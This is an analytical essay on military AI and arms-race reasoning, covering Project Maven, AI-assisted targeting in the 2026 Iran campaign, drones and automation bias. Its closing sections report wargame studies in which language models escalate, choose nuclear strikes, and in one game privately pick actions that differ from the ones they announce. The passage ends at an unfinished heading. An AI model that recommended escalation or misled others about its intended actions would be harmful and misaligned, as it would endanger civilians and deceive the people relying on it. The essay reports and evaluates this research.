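# The AI arms race: whether governments judge military AI's advantages to outweigh its threats

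## The argument that military AI's gains outweigh its threats

Military AI means the AI systems that armed forces build or use, from software that finds spare parts to weapons that choose their own targets. The United States, China, Russia and many smaller powers are developing such systems, and their competition is often called an arms race. Many researchers and officials say governments compete because they judge that the technology will do them more good than harm, or at least less harm than going without it.

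Written out in full, the explanation has five steps.

1. Governments expect large military gains from AI.
2. They know of threats from it, but rank those threats below the gains, or below the danger of falling behind a rival.
3. When rivals rank things this way, each does best to speed up.
4. They do speed up, and cut safety margins along the way.
5. The competition is therefore an arms race.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives a short version of the argument: when one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must match it quickly, and only those willing to undermine safety stay in the race. The passage starts with the competition between countries and doesn't address whether those countries think the technology is worth having in the first place.

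Two rivals could both expect large benefits from AI and still agree to hold back. They could also hurry without skimping on tests. Even if they hurried and skimped on tests, their competition could fall short of what scholars usually mean by an arms race.

### The kinds of military AI

"Military AI" covers systems with little in common. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sorts them by whether they take a direct part in lethal force and how much of the decision people hand over to them.

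Logistics is among the least harmful military uses of AI. DefenseScoop's *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (2026) describes AIAM, a US Army tool that soldiers can query for repair references and parts inventory. They can also use it to record faults, which a supervisor then vets.

Intelligence analysts have more data than they can comfortably look through, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have machine-learning software pick out people and objects in drone video.

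Maven has since become an example of decision support, software that analyses data and recommends options, such as targets, to a human who decides. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Jungherr and colleagues mention reports that American forces relied on AI-enabled target selection in their 2026 air strikes on Iran.

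The speed of cyberattacks is a reason to respond to them without human involvement. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block attacks on American infrastructure automatically. It was suggested that the system might one day also strike back automatically.

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy a target without explicit human permission.

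A government might well think that the gains exceed the threats for AIAM and the reverse for a version of MonsterMind that retaliates, because a wrong part number wastes a mechanic's afternoon, while a wrong decision to retaliate could start a war. Any statement about how governments rate "military AI" as a whole averages over these cases, so it helps to know which kind of system the evidence comes from.

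### Two different claims in step two

Step two joins two claims with an "or", and they are easy to confuse. A government that believes the first, that AI's gains exceed its threats, would want the technology even if it had no rivals. A government that believes only the second, that falling behind a rival is worse than the threats, might build the technology while wishing that nobody had invented it.

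*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates the fear of falling behind with a hypothetical in which military leaders estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the 10 per cent risk, even if losing control would mean human extinction.

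The figures are illustrative. If arming removed all danger of defeat, it would be the better choice for anyone who thinks extinction is less than about ten times as bad as losing the war, since a 10 per cent chance of extinction would replace a 99 per cent chance of defeat. Without a rival, there would be no danger of defeat, and arming would bring a 10 per cent chance of extinction with no benefit, because the example includes no gain from AI except avoiding defeat.

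Much of what officials have said in public compares the risks of AI with the risks of not having it soon enough. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, wrote that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it" (quoted in Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). The Pentagon's January 2026 memo on AI ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". These statements are good evidence that officials feared being late, but they don't show whether those officials would have wanted the technology if they had not been competing with China.

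Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reports that nearly 200 AI agents already run autonomously at the agency, which keeps American forces supplied. The agency would presumably want cheaper paperwork whatever its Chinese counterpart was doing. Its use of these agents therefore supports the belief that gains exceed threats in logistics, but has no bearing on the fear of falling behind.

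The difference affects how much reason a state has to accept limits on military AI. A state that builds mainly out of fear of its rival has a reason to accept a limit that binds them both, provided it can check that the rival complies. A state that builds for the technology's own benefits has much less reason to sign, even if trust between the two improves.

### From ranking to racing

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up arms faster than usual in response to each other. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires "abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent.

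In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. This can happen even when neither side wants a war, and both can end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

A security dilemma can exist without an arms race. Two armies might each shift money from tanks to drones, watching the other nervously, while their budgets barely grow. The dilemma supplies the motive for step three of the argument. In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked: if competitors "go to Terminators", and the machines turn out to make faster decisions, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Work was granting that the automated decisions might be worse than human ones, so the pressure to adopt similar machines would come from their speed alone.

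A belief can create this pressure even if it is wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how wars between smaller powers could lead leaders to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons are decisive, which would increase the pressure to out-produce a rival. The paper cites an assessment by RAND, a US research organisation, which finds that quantity may become better value but cautions that sophisticated platforms will still have a role. A leader who accepted the finding but overlooked the caution would have a reason to race.

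Step four is that rushing reduces safety. Scharre takes this danger seriously and cites a precedent from outside AI, the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft that crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Wallace's definition excludes such domestic pressure. Limited testing of a military AI system therefore establishes step four, as the argument needs it, only if there is also some sign that a rival was the reason.

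Researchers dispute the term "arms race" in step five. Scharre rejects it, and Eslami, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, prefer to describe several overlapping competitions. The term may also affect how nations behave. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can start one, because each nation sees the other's faster investment as a sign of aggressive intent and then treats each round of spending as further proof of a race. If they are right, step five feeds back into step three.

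### How the argument took shape, 2015 to 2017

The idea reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced that July at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories at the launch. By the following January, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

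The letter predicts that if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable", because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, require no rare or expensive raw materials. Every significant military could therefore mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

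The letter acknowledges that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the machines' owner, but adds that this makes it easier to go to war. It concludes that a race would be bad for humanity and leaves open how governments would weigh the same facts. It also assumes that once one power moves the others will follow, which is the third step of the argument, but omits the earlier steps.

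A year later, Geist (2016) replied in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the race was "already well under way", because AI research and defence had historically been connected. Geist also objected to the focus on autonomous weapons, since some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage their own targets and so would fall outside the kind of ban the letter proposed. Geist wanted researchers to manage the race instead, by building a security culture and informal diplomacy between experts. The historical point strongly supports step one, because armed forces have wanted AI for a long time. It is weaker support for the word "race", because a science and the military can be connected for a long time without any rival setting the pace.

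On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Donald Trump has since made a similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites when describing the American belief that a race has already begun.

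The rest of what Putin said supports the argument less clearly. Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that in the same remarks Putin spoke of "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", and did not rank them. He called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and said that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the world, as it does with nuclear technology. The offer can be doubted, but his worry about someone else's monopoly sounds sincere enough, and it belongs with the fear of falling behind.

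Putin's often-quoted talk is also weak evidence about Russian defence policy, because he was giving teenagers career advice. Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) describes an event for the first day of the school year, which organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online. In the opening remarks Putin urged them to choose a profession early and told them that competition is "always strong and even fierce".

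### How to tell what a government thinks

Putin's sentence is an extreme example of how hard it is to tell whether a government thinks military AI's advantages outweigh its threats. Ministries, armed services and legislatures disagree with one another, and outsiders have to infer a government's overall view from documents, spending, votes and surveys, all of which can mislead.

Documents and speeches are the richest source because they give reasons, but governments write them with audiences in mind, and the frankest assessments are probably secret. Scharre points out that American officials trying to push AI through a slow bureaucracy may be reluctant to call the technology immature, and may fear that talk of risks will put engineers off working with the military. A strategy that says little about threats could therefore come from people who worry about them a good deal. Conversely, a ministry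 that worries little about threats may fill a document with safety principles to reassure allies.

Spending is harder to fake, but it doesn't reveal a government's motives. A large budget could just as easily reflect enthusiasm for the technology as fear of being without it. AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, but treats such figures as crude. Money for something like AIAM might be recorded as vehicle maintenance.

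A state's vote on a treaty or a United Nations resolution puts its position on record in front of rivals, but here too the motive is unclear. A state that votes against a ban on autonomous weapons may like the weapons, or may dislike them but expect others to break the ban. A state gives up very little by voting for a non-binding text.

Researchers can use surveys to ask about motives directly, but the people who answer are rarely the people who decide, and officers may give the answer they think their service wants. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They tentatively suggest that some people treat the risks as a reason why their own side must have the technology. If so, widespread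 fear of AI in a survey does not show that the public opposes its military use.

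## What militaries expect to gain from AI

Governments expect large military gains from AI. Armed forces hope it will help them understand the battlefield better, strike faster, field weapons in great numbers, do better in cyberspace and lose fewer soldiers. There is now evidence on some of these hopes, mostly from Ukraine and from the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. But much of it consists of figures for how heavily a military used AI or how many targets it hit, which don't show how much AI contributed to the result.

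### Better intelligence

The Pentagon started Project Maven to get through footage that analysts had no time to watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the figure to show why the Pentagon wanted software to search the imagery first. Analysts then check what the software has marked.

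The data also come in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are rough and come from the programme's founder, but the complaint is believable.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

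A military might reasonably want software that identifies objects in footage even if it is less accurate than human analysts. Suppose analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the footage, and that objects are spread evenly through it. They will see about 10 of every 100 objects and correctly identify about 8, while software that processes all the footage will correctly identify 60. But someone still has to catch the software's mistakes, and if nobody has time, the greater coverage will come with many wrong labels.

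The best-known wartime case is Ukraine. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper from a Harvard study group, describes how Ukraine used software from the American data company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. According to the paper, the resulting picture of Russian positions made precise long-range strikes possible during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. That is plausible, but the strikes also needed long-range weapons, and the paper doesn't estimate how the operation would have gone without the software.

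### From sensor to strike

Officials talk about speed more than any other gain. Palantir's Maven Smart System shortens the time from sensor data to a strike by putting every stage on one screen. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw a box around a possible target in live video, and a user checks it. The software then ranks aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

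In late 2024 the Pentagon gained access to Claude, Anthropic's large language model, through Palantir's software. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that this lets commanders ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

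An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS cites the claim from Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The figures are the official's estimate, and no published test supports them.

Exercises give somewhat better evidence. In 2023 and 2024 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. However, the comparison does not separate Maven's effect from that of faster networks, better sensors and other changes over those twenty years, and the 18th Airborne was not under enemy fire.

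### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chair of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation, named Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly that many targets on the first day. The White House said American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The average was about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

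Estimates of how much faster this was than earlier wars vary widely. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which implies an earlier ceiling of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry describe the tempo as more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, which implies a few hundred targets a day then, so the two comparisons can't share a baseline.

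The opening figure also combines work staff did during the war with work they finished before it. Caine said that long-range weapons hit "hundreds of preplanned targets" in the first phase. AI may have helped with that planning too, but a long target list on the first morning isn't evidence that software found the targets that morning.

Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) cites published Pentagon figures showing that use of Maven on classified networks rose 89 per cent from one month to the next during the campaign. The peak daily volume of text processed by Maven's language models rose more than fortyfold, to about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models take in and produce. Staff clearly wanted the tool, but it is harder to tell whether they made better decisions with it, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran.

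The campaign against Iran suggests that fast targeting is not enough to win a war. On 8 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) describes American intelligence assessments from early May, which found that Iran still had about 70 per cent of both its mobile launchers and its prewar missiles. It had also regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. The White House rejected this account and repeated that Iran's military had been "crushed".

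The Pentagon preferred to cite the fall in Iranian attacks. Hegseth said on 19 March that missile and drone attacks on American forces were down 90 per cent, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. This could be accurate and still fit the intelligence, because a launcher behind a blocked tunnel can't fire until someone digs it out. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* describes an assessment from around the start of April that about half of the launchers had survived, while Israeli officials said 25 per cent, not counting the buried ones.

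American commanders had sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites, because they were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. Maven could not relieve that shortage, which was the main constraint in this part of the campaign. Faster targeting helps an air force most when its main constraint is finding targets.

### Civilian deaths

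On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while other counts run to 175 or more. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission reached a similar finding on a strike that released tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 civilians. Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame for the Minab strike more than 120 days later. In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

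Accounts of AI's part in the Minab strike differ in emphasis. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the site had once been part of a military base. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, and nobody updated the entry there. The database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced years ago.

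People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They said work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg investigation, adds that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended its programme for reducing civilian casualties.

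Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes the opposite view in its headline, and some officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. But these accounts are largely compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, and Maven passed it on to other people who had little time to question it. The same mistake might have happened in an older, slower process, but someone might also have had time to check a recent photograph.

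The strike therefore can't show how much harm AI causes, because too much else went wrong at once. But it weakens the case for measuring success by counting targets, because if the school was on the list, as Bloomberg's sources say, it is one of the 13,000 targets counted.

The military responded by giving the software more tasks. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct an outdated entry in the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The Pentagon evidently remained confident in the technology after Minab, which is good evidence for step one of the argument, which concerns what governments expect.

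### Cheap mass

Militaries also hope to replace a few expensive platforms with many cheap ones. An attacker can lose most of its drones and still succeed, because the defender has to stop every one that comes near something valuable. But each remotely piloted drone needs a trained pilot and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. AI could reduce the need for both by steering drones over the last stretch of their flight and by coordinating groups so that one person can direct several aircraft.

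*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military deploys such software at scale, using small AI models with millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer with roughly a fourteenth of the power of the company's H200 data-centre chip.

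Automatic targeting has produced useful but limited results. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that it captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. This modest claim deserves some weight because drone makers usually have a commercial reason to exaggerate their products' abilities.

Not all drones use AI. A soldier wearing video goggles can fly a cheap drone with no AI on board into a tank. Many of the lessons about drones from the war in Ukraine concern low prices and mass production, and would hold even if every drone had a human pilot. The evidence that drones changed the war is much stronger than the evidence that AI did.

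The case for using large numbers of cheap weapons rests on what analysts call the cost exchange, the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it. In a hypothetical case where a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $4 million, each interception costs the defender 80 times what the drone costs the attacker, or 160 times if the defender fires two missiles to be sure. The defender may still be right to fire. If the drone has an even chance of destroying a $100 million radar, letting it through costs $50 million on average. But a defender who fires every night will run out of missiles long before the attacker runs out of money.

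The war with Iran showed why a military would want weapons that it can make quickly. American forces used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, and Lockheed Martin makes about 650 a year. If they fired them over the 38 days of the air campaign, they used about 34 a day, or 19 days of production. Even at the 2,000 a year that the company plans to reach, each day of the campaign would have used about six days of production. Iran was also firing ballistic missiles, so only some of those Patriots can have been used against drones, and these figures are not evidence about AI itself.

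The United States has reached the same conclusion about its own attacks. It fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran, around ten times what it buys in a year. It also used low-cost one-way drones from a programme called LUCAS alongside them, according to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*.

### Cyber operations

In cyberspace, AI could help attackers find flaws in an enemy's software and write code to exploit them, but it could also help defenders repair those flaws first. CSIS suggests that AI coding agents could in principle make Maven more secure, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed using them for that.

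Armed forces rarely publish the results of cyber operations, so the expected gain from using AI in them rests more on reasoning than on public evidence. That reasoning gives states a stronger basis for fearing they will fall behind than for expecting gains. If AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, two rivals that both adopt it may end up where they started, but a state that goes without it will be worse off.

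### Fewer soldiers at risk

Commanders can send machines where they would hesitate to send people. The Belfer Center paper cites the US Navy's uncrewed surface vessels, which can enter contested waters without endangering sailors or costly ships. The Air Force's "loyal wingman" is a similar idea, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one.

Lower military casualties are probably the gain that critics dispute least. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons accepted that they would reduce losses, but objected that this would make it easier to go to war. It is hard to say how many lives AI in particular has saved, because remote control and long range already keep people out of danger. The US Navy can strike Iran with Tomahawk missiles without sending a pilot over the country, and it was firing Tomahawks decades before Maven. Any reduction in casualties also benefits only the side that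 owns the machines, and does not protect people in Minab.

### Whether moving first brings a lasting lead

Belief in a first-mover advantage gives states a reason to adopt AI quickly, whereas the gains described so far would only give them a reason to adopt it at some point. On this view, the first state to adopt it gains an advantage that latecomers can't easily reverse, either because it can use its lead before they catch up or because the lead helps it get further ahead.

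The Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and American companies make the best ones. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that the Pentagon will have a strategic advantage as long as these companies stay ahead and the Pentagon can integrate and test their models. Using the models in the field could strengthen the lead, because the military collects new data to improve them.

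Elbaum, though, writes mainly about how quickly such a lead can disappear. The article cites Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, which found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to how well they would identify a missile launcher. But the narrowing gap is still a striking sign of how fast general ability spreads.

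Elbaum blames much of the change on distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", without needing the teacher's code. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent about $600 to further train a small Meta model, which had originally cost about $82,000 to train, on answers from a stronger OpenAI model. It then followed instructions much as the stronger model did. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive use of new models for a period before their public release, which implies that the advantage lasts only until everyone else can query them.

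Gupta and Reddie go further and doubt that having the most advanced AI models matters much for weapons. Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that comply with American export controls. Many military tasks don't need such models, as Ukraine's drones show. Gupta and Reddie also point to Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to spot radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Someone with suitable pictures and ordinary hardware can build a detector like that without a leading model.

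AI is also general-purpose, and companies sell the same models to many customers. Smaller states that cannot afford to train a frontier model can license one, as the Belfer Center paper observes. Even the United States does not own the model it used against Iran. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In May 2026 the department increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting new models to those networks takes a lot of work, but the department is assuming that other companies' models can do the same work.

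Practical knowledge also spreads, though often without involving AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military know-how. It also reports that Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 the next year and 233 the year after that, then 260 in just the first half of 2023. The paper notes that human skill, not AI, is what has spread so far.

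A rival can copy a model more easily than an organisation that knows how to use it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. The 18th Airborne Corps needed repeated exercises, trained staff and connected data to cut its targeting cell to 20 people, and a rival that stole or distilled a model would get none of these. A lead in integration may well outlast a lead in models, but a military can't get ahead on integration just by rushing the newest model into service.

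If leads in AI models are short, being first seems unlikely to bring a permanent advantage. The fear of being second is harder to dismiss, because although a six-month gap would matter little over a decade of peace, generals have to plan for a possible war during those six months.

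## What governments fear from military AI

Besides falling behind, governments fear that military AI could pick the wrong targets and that people could approve them too readily. They also fear that it could speed up a crisis until leaders can't keep up, that a capable system could do things its operators never intended, and that an enemy could use AI against them.

A government can reduce the risk of mistakes, escalation and loss of control from its own AI by building less of it or testing it more. Neither makes an enemy's AI less dangerous, and the obvious response to that threat is to build more AI of its own. A defence minister who calls military AI a grave threat might therefore be arguing for restraint or for more spending on it.

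### Wrong targets and misplaced trust

A person checks the recommendations of software like Maven, so a wrong one does harm only if that person accepts it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, weakens this check. It can also lead to inaction when someone misses a danger because the machine gave no alert.

More accurate software may worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states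 to train their staff against this bias.

People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

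Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 10 seconds or less to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

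In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the total, when nobody could make this mistake. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

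The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The number of rounds counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with a participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

Training may not explain why the cadets did better. They took part in 2025. The public, who came from nine countries, took part in 2022, when AI tools were much less familiar. Cadets also scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 per cent. That is barely better than guessing, which gave the public good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge they can't prove training caused it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon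 official, calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now" in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 4.6 per cent), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to the description is sensible if it is accurate, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In a war, officers have to take the military's word that it tested a system properly. If commanders cut testing short and vouch for the system anyway, these assurances could mislead their best-trained officers in particular.

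The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and nothing was at stake if they were wrong. Central Command's staff had far more targets to judge in Iran, where mistakes could cause deaths. The experiment is good evidence that people differ in how easily a machine misleads them, but much weaker evidence about how often machines mislead people in war.

### Escalation at machine speed

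A crisis or war escalates when it becomes more violent or widens in scope, whether or not anyone intended it to. AI could cause escalation by leaving leaders too little time to think, a fear that Chinese scholars share. Suppose two countries each run a system that retaliates automatically against cyberattacks, and each system takes a minute to respond to the other. If an official needs an hour to learn that the first attack was a false alarm, the systems may have struck 60 times between them by then.

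AI could also contribute to conflict more slowly, if leaders take advice from language models that tend to recommend force. Several research groups have tested for this tendency in simulations where language models run imaginary or real countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations. All five escalated early on, and none moved significantly towards peace. The models also steadily built up their nations' armed forces, even though the game rewarded disarmament with political stability.

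In the scenario that began without any conflict, nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions launched about 20 per run, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and the models are now very old.

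Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

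Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models threatened nuclear war freely. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulates accidents by randomly making some actions more extreme than the player chose. The opponent can't tell that these actions are accidental. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

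GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem restrained.

The game's rules help explain these results. The side that takes the more extreme action on a turn generally gains territory, and a large enough lead in territory wins the game. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but escalation is still often an advantage. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model because of its restraint.

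Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different result from Payne's by asking one question at a time. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios. Each put a real nuclear-armed state in the leading role and offered five options, from not escalating to using nuclear weapons. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 had used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study.

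Part of this gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models, scenarios and rules.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

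### How far the simulations apply to real command

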